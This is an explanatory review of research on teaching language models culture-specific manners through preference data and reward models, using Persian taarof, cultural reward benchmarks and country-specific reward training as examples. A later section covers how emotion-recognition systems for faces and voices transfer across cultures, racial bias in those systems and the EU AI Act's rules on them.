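Preference training has taught small models some manners that differ between cultures, such as when to turn down a free taxi ride. It works only if whoever judges the replies knows the custom and at least one reply follows it. Most collections of human preferences fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Researchers have begun using etiquette guides and the judgements of larger models to make up for this.

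### Whose preferences train the models

Many preference datasets record little about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023, 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries talked with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects. For each opening message, they rated up to four replies, each from a different model.

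The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the result suited the American sample as a whole, but it left non-white participants worse off than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose.

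The most popular model among Americans won only 45 per cent of the time against three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but the 45 per cent is weak evidence, because people with identical tastes would also pick different models if each model answered some questions better than others.

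PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the replies people choose between also express too narrow a range of values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing them replies that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

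When a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, a religious rater may want a reply that draws on faith. If all four replies on offer are secular, the rater can only pick the best secular one, and the model never learns what the rater wanted. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four replies from the same model included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent.

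The team then trained models on both kinds of replies, using an AI judge to pick the ones that best expressed a chosen value. Models trained on PRISM's original replies expressed that value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied replies, that rose to 70 to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used the varied method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

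These experiments concern broad values, but the same problem applies to manners. If every draft reply accepts an offer straight away, no rater can teach the model to refuse first.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) looked for biases in finished reward models. Seven open models, mostly tested in 2024, scored the possible answers to American opinion polls, and Elle compared the scores with how different groups had answered. The best-matched groups were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and included Southerners and people with less formal education.

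That is surprising, given how secular the chatbots' replies were. The method may be part of the reason, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. The results are better evidence that reward models share some bias than that they share this particular one.

### Taarof, the etiquette of offer and refusal

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often refuse things they want and offer things they expect others to refuse. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying.

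The right response depends on who is speaking and where. An employee should at first decline a coffee from the boss. But a chief executive should try the traditional tea an employee has brought to a meeting, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) turns rules like these into 450 role-play scenarios, based on academic and cultural references and reviewed by five native speakers. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. A model replies as one of the people in the scenario, and GPT-4 checks whether the reply does what the custom requires.

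The researchers tested five models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, including heritage speakers, who typically learn Persian from family while living outside Persian-speaking countries.

| Correct replies (%) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
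| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models were generally polite but often failed to follow taarof. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent did what taarof required. At least 42.8 per cent of the replies were therefore polite but inappropriate under taarof, and a reward for general politeness would have reinforced them.

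When the scenarios were written in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. In tests of emotional judgement, however, prompting a model in the group's own language often made it less accurate. This may be because responding to Persian dialogue involves predicting what a Persian speaker would probably say, which is close to what text prediction teaches, whereas the emotion tests require a model to describe people from outside.

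#### Training a model to refuse politely

The team then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They used 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept all variations of a scenario in the same set. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on good replies. The other was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

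| Correct replies by Llama 3 8B (%) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| After DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 |

Where taarof was expected, putting twelve examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning on good replies alone, so the model had probably already learned more about the custom than its initial replies showed. DPO did much better. Its training pairs put a reply that follows the custom next to one that breaks it, which shows what has to change more directly than good replies alone do.

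A model could score high in the first column by refusing everything. DPO doesn't seem to have taught the model to do this, because the score in the second column also rose. But the percentages imply that the second column covers only 27 test scenarios, and that DPO raised the number of correct replies from 17 to 19.

The score of 79.5 per cent is close to the 81.8 per cent scored by native speakers, but the native speakers answered a different selection of scenarios. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training pairs and judged the results, although its judgements matched people's in 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

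Some of the improvement is subtle. In one scenario, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of a car. The model asked to sit in the back both before and after training, but the reason it gave changed from looking at the countryside to not taking the grandfather's seat. Only the second reply counted as correct, because the custom is about deferring to an elder.

The scenarios end after a single reply, whereas real taarof can take several rounds of offers and refusals. The scenarios therefore can't test whether a model would stop refusing and accept at the right point.

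### Do reward models respond to culture or to its labels?

The taarof experiment needed hand-checked examples of one custom. To teach many customs at once, developers would need a reward model that recognises good manners in each culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing reward models can do this.

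CARB, a test of reward models, has 8,576 items in ten languages, each standing for one culture. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language (such as the meaning of idioms). A reward model has to pick the one suitable reply out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best performer was Qwen3-235B, a general language model used as a judge, which averaged 76.5 per cent. The best model built to give scores averaged 73.0 per cent. Questions about values were the hardest, and those about safety were the easiest.

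These scores may overstate cultural understanding. Leading models wrote the correct replies from accurate notes about the culture, while a mixed group of 24 models wrote the wrong ones from notes that didn't match it, so a reward model could sometimes find the correct reply just by choosing the best-written one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore altered replies from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the test, using 100 items from each. One change replaced the cultural content but kept the label, so that a reply might still mention China while describing something that isn't Chinese. This should change the score a lot. The other changes were superficial and should have little effect on the score: removing the label, translating the reply or rephrasing it. Of the ten reward models tested, only the three strongest changed their scores mainly in response to the content, while the other seven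 were affected more by the superficial changes.

The language of an answer isn't a wholly superficial cue, since someone who asks a question in Arabic may reasonably dislike an answer in Spanish. Rewarding cultural labels is a clearer problem, because a language model trained with one of the weaker reward models could learn to mention a culture often instead of following its customs.

To address this, the team trained judges to write down criteria suited to the culture before choosing a reply. This raised a small Qwen model's CARB score from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. But an earlier training method for judges reached 75.5 per cent with the same data, so most of the improvement probably came from the data.

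Across 17 reward models, CARB scores predicted how well the language models trained with them performed on cultural tests, but scores on a general multilingual test did not. This suggests that developers who choose a reward model by its general ranking may choose a poor one for cultural training.

### Rewarding norms that the scenario leaves unstated

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for situations where, as in everyday life, nobody says which custom applies. They turned 1,636 norms from three existing datasets into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, without stating the norm in any scenario.

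For each norm, GPT-5.5 invented up to three settings with different times, places and relationships, and a model wrote a scenario and a question for each setting. Another copy of GPT-5.5 then answered the question without being given the norm, and a third checked the answer against it. If the scenario revealed the norm or the answer didn't reflect it, further copies revised the scenario. The team discarded scenarios that still failed after five rounds.

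In one scenario, someone leaving a German workplace receives a farewell gift. The norm is to open it straight away. A reply that suggests thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private sounds considerate but breaks the norm. The general reward models in the comparison scored that reply higher than one that suggests opening the gift in front of the group, while CRISP's reward model scored it lower.

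This procedure kept a scenario only if GPT-5.5 could infer the norm from it, so the data leaves out customs that GPT-5.5 can't recognise. CRISP may therefore be better at passing a large model's knowledge of manners to small models than at teaching customs that no model has learned.

#### How the reward model learned

The preferences in CRISP's training data came from a model too. Various language models wrote replies to the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm, scored each reply from 1 to 5. The team paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do with human choices.

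To check the evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol, two people scored 100 replies. Their scores agreed with the evaluator's about as well as with each other's. But two people can't represent 19 cultures, and they, like the evaluator, had been told the norms. The check therefore shows that the evaluator applies a stated norm much as people do, but not that people in Iran or Mexico would endorse the norm.

The researchers first used the reward model to choose the best of 16 replies, without training the language model. They tried this on NormCompass, their own test of 222 scenarios based on norms left out of training, and on *CultureForest* (2026), a test that two of the researchers helped create.

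*CultureForest* covers 53 countries and regions, and judges each reply against three norms. In its open-ended version, a small model decides whether the reply satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral. A reply scores 100 if it satisfies every norm, −50 if all the verdicts are neutral and −100 if it violates every norm. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much as strict ones. Models are evidently better at recognising a custom in a list than at following it in their own replies. Leading models chose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time in the multiple-choice version, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored only 59.9 in the open-ended version.

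CRISP's larger reward model chose replies that averaged 60.2 on CultureForest, compared with 56.9 for replies picked at random. All seven general reward models did slightly worse than random, including one with 70 billion parameters.

### Training with the cultural reward

Yuan and colleagues then used the reward model to train three small language models. Each model wrote eight replies to each scenario, and training favoured the replies that scored above the average for the eight. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including those on CulShield, a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge.

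| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (−100 to 100) | CulShield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CuSiR, an earlier cultural reward | 3.08 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| CRISP with a check on norms | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

The check in the last row is a second reward, given when the model uses the correct norm to explain its reply. It is meant to stop the model from choosing the right action for an unrelated reason.

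#### Why did the score collapse?

The general reward model cut Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score by more than half, and Yuan and colleagues don't establish why. They rule out formatting errors, because the score still fell from 56.7 to 24.3 when they counted only replies in the required format.

Loss of cultural knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because the same training improved the CulShield score. The reward's lack of access to the norm cannot be the whole problem, because the cultural part of CuSiR's reward had access to it and training with CuSiR still produced almost the same collapse. But CuSiR used an older language model, Llama 3 8B, to judge the replies, and two of the three parts of its reward concerned social behaviour and politeness.

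The training may have made replies narrower, which would fit the results. A NormCompass scenario tests one norm, so a reply can do well by handling one thing properly. CultureForest tests three, and gives a neutral verdict for any norm the reply doesn't address. If about a fifth of the verdicts changed from satisfied to neutral, or about a sixth from satisfied to violated, that would account for the whole fall. (These fractions follow from the scoring rule and are not in the paper.) Another possibility is that training produced an unfamiliar style that the small judging model scored wrongly. Counting each kind of verdict before and after training, and having people read a sample of the replies, would help settle the question.

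Whatever the cause, the collapse shows that a reward can raise a model's score on one measure of manners while sharply lowering its score on another. A developer who tested only on NormCompass would have concluded that the general reward model was helping.

#### How much did CRISP teach?

CRISP's improvement on NormCompass is the larger of the two, but the same evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced both the training and test scores. The models may have learned some of its scoring preferences as well as the norms. CultureForest is a better check because it uses a different judge, but the researchers restricted it to 1,870 questions from cultures in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether learning German and Thai manners helps with, say, Kenyan ones.

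On this check, cultural training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 1.4 points and the larger Qwen3-8B's by 0.01, from 60.07 to 60.08. Training with the general reward model cut Qwen3-8B's score to 29.4, so the main benefit of cultural training for that model was avoiding the damage that the other rewards caused. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, gained 11.9 points, or 9.2 when the team counted only correctly formatted replies. Cultural training may mainly help models that start with poor manners.

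A breakdown of the NormCompass results fits this pattern. Training with CRISP raised the average score of a model's replies from 2.3 to 3.2 where its original explanation had missed the norm, but lowered it from 4.8 to 4.4 where the explanation had identified the norm clearly. Chance probably accounts for part of both changes, because each model gave only one reply per scenario, and an unusually good or bad reply tends to be followed by one closer to the model's average.

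### Balancing a country's preferences against everyone else's

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each country. A model trained on a few dozen people may learn their oddities along with their customs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this risk by comparing each person's choice with the scores of a general reward model.

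The method, SCPO, has two steps. The first removes choices that the general model already predicts, since they contain little that is specific to the country. The second gives each remaining choice a weight:

weight = e^((general score of chosen reply − general score of rejected reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The setting β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a choice gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model scored the rejected reply half a point higher, but only 0.05 if the gap was three points. Training therefore concentrates on mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues argue that strong disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions.

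SCPO was tested on PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. With an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the average accuracy in predicting people's choices was 58.6 per cent before training, 62.1 after ordinary training on each country's data and 63.4 after SCPO. With the newer Tülu 3 reward model, ordinary training reached 62.9 per cent, and the best version of SCPO, which used only the weighting, reached 63.0. SCPO's clearest advantage is that it can match or slightly beat ordinary training with about half the data, at least with the older model.

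Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the choices that contradict the general model. The tuned version of SCPO predicted 28.7 per cent of them, barely more than ordinary training (27.4). Training only on such choices, without the weights, raised this to 63.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on all choices to 46.9 per cent. The researchers regard a very high score on the contradicting choices as a sign of bias, so they prefer the balanced version.

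That makes sense if the disagreements are mostly noise, but it is a poor way to learn something like taarof. A general reward model may score the reply that graciously accepts the driver's offer much higher than the refusal. The larger that gap, the less weight SCPO gives to an Iranian who prefers the refusal. SCPO therefore treats a custom that outsiders find strange the same way it treats a mistake. It would help to have several people from the same country judge the same pair of replies, because mistakes would tend to differ between people while a custom would show up repeatedly. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could already try this for five countries.

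### One model per culture, or one that adjusts

Separate models keep the larger or more emphatic group from winning everywhere, as it does when preferences are pooled. They also let people in a country inspect and change their own model without affecting anybody else's. But they need enough data from every country, and developers have to decide in advance how to group people. The survey behind Community Alignment found wide differences within all five countries, so a model trained on the average Brazilian's preferences would still misjudge many Brazilians.

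An adjustable model learns from everyone and takes the culture, or facts about the user, as part of its input. CRISP, for example, uses one reward model for 19 cultures and gives it the name of the relevant culture with each scenario. Such a model can learn once that hosts like guests to feel welcome, and then learn how the details differ by culture. It can also respond to facts that a national model ignores, such as that the guest is the host's boss.

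However, telling a model whom to imitate is not enough to adjust it. Elle tried three ways of prompting reward models to take a group's point of view, and most of the models matched the group better without the prompt. These were older models that had not been trained to adjust. CRISP's results suggest that a reward model can learn to use a culture's name if its training data shows how the right answer changes between cultures.

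The name can also bring out stereotypes. In one taarof scenario, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, explaining that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran "especially given our genders". Taarof does call for an initial refusal here, but not because of gender. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both followed taarof 13 to 14 percentage points more often with women than with men, and models often justified their replies with gender stereotypes, such as the idea that men should pay. A reward that checks only whether the model refused would reinforce this reasoning. That is a reason to check the explanation too, as CRISP's second reward does.

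Separate models don't remove the danger, because a company still has to decide which one each person gets. If it decides by name, language or location, it may give an Iranian Canadian a model that treats every refusal as a ritual. Heritage speakers gave the expected reply in only 60 per cent of the scenarios that called for taarof, so many of them might find such a model's manners odd.

Nobody has yet compared the two designs using the same data and starting model. On present evidence, an adjustable model seems better, provided it adjusts to the situation and to what users say about themselves rather than to a guess about their background. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them. A model can also ask users about the situation. Before helping someone answer a dinner invitation, it could ask where the host is from and how well the two know each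 other.

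## Do systems that read faces and voices work on people unlike those they were trained on?

Systems that read faces and voices usually lose accuracy on new groups of people. Culture is only one possible reason, because recordings of a new group often also come from a different room, with different equipment and different people judging the emotions. Tests that separate some of these changes suggest that a new recording set-up can reduce accuracy more than a new language can.

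### How a recording becomes an emotion label

Developers first collect recordings. Some ask actors to speak a fixed sentence in several emotions, while others take clips from podcasts or television. They then label each clip with either the emotion the actor was trying to express or the one that most listeners heard. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. It leaves out podcast clips for which no single emotion won the listeners' vote, so the test omits some of the hardest cases.

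Software then reduces each clip to measurements. These may include pitch and loudness for a voice, and gaze direction, head angle and the movement of individual muscles for a face. Many newer systems use a large neural network that has learned its own measurements from other recordings. Finally, a **classifier** learns which combinations of measurements go with which label, and gives each emotion a probability for any new clip.

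The classifier learns that a cue goes with a label, but not why. In an invented example, a company trains a system to detect whether listeners are engaged, using recordings of people who nod 8 times a minute when engaged and 4 times when bored. The system learns to label anyone who nods more than 6 times a minute as engaged. The company then uses it on two groups who also nod to be polite.

| Invented group | Nods per minute when bored | Nods per minute when engaged | Result with a cut-off of 6 |
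|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 4 | 8 | All correct |
| Group B | 9 | 12 | Everyone labelled engaged |
| Group C | 9 | 9 | Everyone labelled engaged |

In group B, nodding still separates engaged people from bored ones, so the company can fix the system by raising the cut-off to about 10. In group C, nodding is unrelated to engagement, so no cut-off will work and the system needs a different cue. The system's output is the same for both groups, so the company can't use it to tell which problem it has.

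Research on depression provides a real case that resembles group B. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) compared facial signs of depression in a German clinical trial and in E-DAIC, a collection of American interviews. Models trained on one dataset to estimate the severity of someone's depression failed almost completely on the other. Models trained only to separate depressed people from others still ranked people fairly well, but often put the cut-off between the two groups in the wrong place. In one comparison, the ranking was good but the final labels scored only 0.33 out of 1.

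### Recognising emotion in unfamiliar speech

**Cross-corpus testing** means training a system on one collection of recordings and testing it on another. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024 that takes speech and produces text. They fine-tuned copies of it on four English datasets and tested each copy on all four. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

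| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D (actors, 6 emotions) | IEMOCAP (actors, 4 emotions) | MELD (television, 7 emotions) | MSP-Podcast (podcasts, 8 emotions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The copies averaged 60.5 on the dataset they were fine-tuned on and 54.1 on the others. That drop is modest compared with the difference between datasets, since every copy scored at least 68 on the two acted datasets and below 40 on the other two. The copy fine-tuned on television even did better on podcasts than the copy fine-tuned on podcasts.

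These figures may make the model look better than it is, since its makers haven't disclosed its original training data, which could include some of the same recordings. A smaller, purpose-built system did much worse. *SETEAB* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 37.5 per cent when the system was trained on one of four English speech datasets and tested on another, which was still the best average among the systems compared. Because all four datasets are in English, a change of language can't explain the low score.

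#### Acted and natural speech

Across all 35 collections, the fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech. The natural category includes television, such as MELD, which comes from the sitcom *Friends*. Natural recordings are often noisier and their emotions milder, but they also contain different cues. When an actor reads the same sentence angrily and then sadly, the system can use only the voice to tell the emotions apart, whereas someone on a podcast usually chooses words that fit the feeling.

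In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio, without any fine-tuning, transcribe the speech before naming the emotion. This lowered its score on 22 of the 28 acted datasets but raised it on six of the seven natural ones. The exception was Urdu, which the researchers connect to how little Urdu such models have been trained on. A second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did worse on all seven natural datasets when it transcribed first, so not every model can use the words.

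#### Languages and labels

Training data from a more closely related language does not always give better results. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports that a model trained on Thai recognised emotions in German and Italian recordings better than one trained on the English IEMOCAP recordings, even though English is far more closely related to German than Thai is. The number of speakers may matter more than the language, since the Thai collection has 200 and IEMOCAP has 10.

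Labels can also differ between datasets. In the table above, CREMA-D's labels record what the actors intended, while the other three record what listeners perceived. A model trained on one kind of label will score lower on the other, even if it interprets the voices equally well. IEMOCAP has no examples of disgust, fear or surprise, but MELD has all three, which probably helps explain the lowest score in the table.

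Researchers can isolate the effect of labels by keeping the recordings the same. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) trained models on the same podcasts with different ways of combining listeners' votes. Models trained with the minority votes included did better on a separate collection of improvised scenes than models trained only on the most popular answer. Some apparent failures on new speakers may therefore start with how developers simplified listeners' judgements of the training recordings.

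### Engagement in European and Japanese conversations

The NoXi recordings allow a closer comparison of cultures, because everyone did the same task. In each session, an "expert" talked by video about a favourite subject to a "novice" in another room. About five minutes in, a researcher interrupted by telephoning the novice or walking into the room. The original recordings come from France, Germany and Britain. Funk, Okada and André (2024), in *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J*, added 48 conversations in Japanese and 18 in Chinese, all recorded in Japan. André's group at the University of Augsburg has worked on both sets.

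More than 40 annotators from four countries watched the videos and rated how engaged each person seemed at every moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual annotators' ratings typically differed by 0.14 to 0.15. The table shows how strongly some behaviours correlated with the novice's engagement. The Chinese conversations did not yet have engagement ratings.

| Correlation with the novice's engagement | German | French | English | Japanese |
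|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Overall body movement | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| The expert's engagement | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.51 |

Japanese partners tended to seem engaged at the same time, which Funk and colleagues attribute to a stronger need for harmony. German and English novices seemed much less engaged when silent, but silence made little difference in the Japanese ratings. Within Europe, energetic hand movements went with slightly lower engagement among Germans and slightly higher engagement among the French.

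The nods that the software counted had little influence on the models' predictions of engagement, although Japanese novices nodded 8.0 times a minute, compared with 6.5 for the Germans and 6.1 for the French. The software missed many small nods, especially Japanese ones, so the real difference in nodding may be larger.

#### How far the models fell

Funk and colleagues trained small neural networks on each language group, then tested them on four conversations from every group. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

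| Trained on | German | French | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| French | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| English | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Japanese | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| All three European groups | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| All four groups | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

The square roots of these figures give the typical errors on the original scale. The German model was typically wrong by 0.21 on Japanese conversations, compared with 0.13 for the Japanese model. The Japanese model was also typically wrong by 0.21 on German conversations, compared with 0.09 for the German model. Models lost much less accuracy when they were trained on one European group and tested on another.

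The team then gave each model one more pass of training on recordings from another group. The European models' errors on Japanese conversations fell to 0.015 or 0.016, slightly better than the original Japanese model. The Japanese model's errors fell to 0.011 on German, 0.016 on French and 0.021 on English. The adaptation to Japanese used few recordings, because the team excluded 37 of the 48 Japanese sessions, which had fewer annotators. (The paper refers in one place to testing the adapted models on training recordings and in another to a test set. If they did use training recordings, the recovery is overstated.)

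The models may have recovered quickly largely by shifting their baseline, as the company could do for group B, rather than by learning how Japanese people show interest. The Japanese conversations had noticeably higher engagement ratings on average, so the predictions of a model trained on Germans would tend to be too low. If its predictions were otherwise as good as the Japanese model's but all 0.17 too low, that alone would raise the error from 0.017 to 0.045, the figure in the table. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The higher ratings could also come from the annotators, if those in one country used the scale more generously than those in another.

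### A new language or a new room?

A yearly competition called MultiMediate uses the NoXi recordings. Its test set includes 12 NoXi conversations in extra languages (Indonesian, Spanish, Italian and Arabic). *MultiMediate'23* (2023) reports that these conversations come from the same three European sites as the rest of NoXi. The competition also includes discussions in German among four seated people, filmed in an office with a different set of cameras.

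Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*, trained simple models on NoXi's English, French and German conversations, using one type of measurement for each model. A score of 1 means that a model's predictions match the ratings exactly, and 0 means that they are useless.

| Measurements used | English, French and German | Four new languages, same sites | German group discussions, new set-up |
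|---|---|---|---|
| Video, learned by a large network | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Body and hand positions | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Voice, learned by a large network | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Voice, 88 standard acoustic measures | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Changing the language reduced the scores by between 0.05 and 0.13. Changing the setting but keeping the language German reduced three of the four scores almost to zero. Cameras and microphones may not be the only reason, because a group discussion is also a different kind of conversation. People who speak Arabic or Indonesian at a European research site may have picked up some local habits, so these conversations are a better test of new languages than of new cultures.

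The competition's entrants did far better than these simple models. The best scores in 2026 were 0.82 on the original languages, 0.80 on the four new ones and 0.75 on the group discussions, where entrants could adapt their models using a few labelled sessions. The best score on the Japanese and Chinese conversations was only 0.66, even though the training data included both languages. Noisier ratings could account for some of this gap, since fewer people had rated many of the Japanese sessions. Progress also seems to be slowing, as the best score on the original languages had risen by only 0.03 in a year.

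### Race and emotion labels

A system can also read people from the same country differently depending on their race. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. She reported in The Conversation that Face++ rated Black faces as twice as angry as white faces on average, and Microsoft's Face API rated them as three times as contemptuous. When she compared players who smiled equally, both programs were still more likely to give Black players the negative label. With Microsoft's program, the difference disappeared as smiles widened, so the bias was strongest when the expression was ambiguous.

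More recent models can interpret a picture and a written question together. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of this kind: Gemma 3, LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision and MiniCPM-V. The researchers used 2,100 descriptions of real events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, and 400 photographs of Asian, Black, Latin and white people with neutral expressions. They asked the models to name the main emotion a particular person would feel in response to an event. The questions gave the person's race and gender in words, showed a photograph, or did both.

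When the question stated the person's race in words, the models chose anger about 39 per cent more often for Black people than for Asian people. They chose shame most often for Asian people, and guilt more often for white people than for Latin people. The differences were smaller when the models had only a photograph. They identified race correctly in 77 per cent of the photographs, so a failure to recognise it doesn't explain the smaller differences. Among the Black people pictured, the models chose anger most often for those with the darkest skin, though this comparison used only 16 photographs of each gender for each skin tone.

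The faces were neutral, so this experiment measures which emotions models associate with people rather than how well they read expressions. Both matter in practice, because a system that associates someone with anger may also be quicker to detect it in an ambiguous face. The result seems to conflict with *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022), which found less bias with text alone than with audio or video. But the text in that study recorded what people said, whereas Kamruzzaman and colleagues' text named the person's race.

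None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026 that take live audio or video, and Zhang and colleagues didn't examine differences between speakers when they tested audio models. The existing results are a good reason to check newer systems for bias, but they don't show how biased those systems are.

### The European Union's rules

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety purposes. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that, under official guidelines, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions supports this distinction.

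Recital 44 of the Act gives the reasons. It describes serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because expressions vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse.

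That last reason helps explain why the ban stops there. A system that misreads Japanese employees would presumably misread Japanese shoppers too, yet emotion recognition in shops is generally legal. Such systems count as high-risk, so the companies that make and use them have further duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and delayed many of these duties. The duties for emotion recognition now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The duty to tell people when emotion recognition is being used was not delayed, and starts on 2 August 2026 according to VdA, another law firm.

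Campaigners wanted the ban to go further. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* criticises legislators for not addressing the use of emotion recognition on migrants. The Act's reasons for the ban seem to apply to border checks too, since these involve at least as great an imbalance of power as offices do and bring together people from many cultures.

The exceptions depend on a system's purpose, not on how well it works. A medical system's cut-off could still be wrong for a new population, as the depression models' cut-offs were.

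### Would context and more varied data solve the problem?

Developers can reply that these problems come from narrow training data and from clips taken out of context, and that both are fixable. Some of the evidence supports them. The model trained on all four NoXi groups predicted Japanese engagement better than the model trained only on Japanese conversations, although it predicted European engagement slightly less well than the European model. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026) describes a study of faces in which training on more age groups tended to improve results on ages missing from the training data.

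A few labelled examples from the new setting can also help a lot. *M4SER* (2025) describes a system trained on television dialogue and then adapted to IEMOCAP's actors. With at most 60 labelled examples of each of four emotions, it reached 75.9 per cent accuracy.

The right context can also help. Qwen2-Audio did better on most natural speech after it had transcribed the words. In *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave a model more information about the other person's behaviour in the conversation, which raised its score on the Japanese and Chinese recordings from 0.67 to 0.68. Adding a marker for each recording's source dataset instead raised it to 0.71. However, the marker stands for everything distinctive about a dataset, including its cameras, annotators and culture. A system used on someone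 from an unfamiliar group would have no suitable marker.

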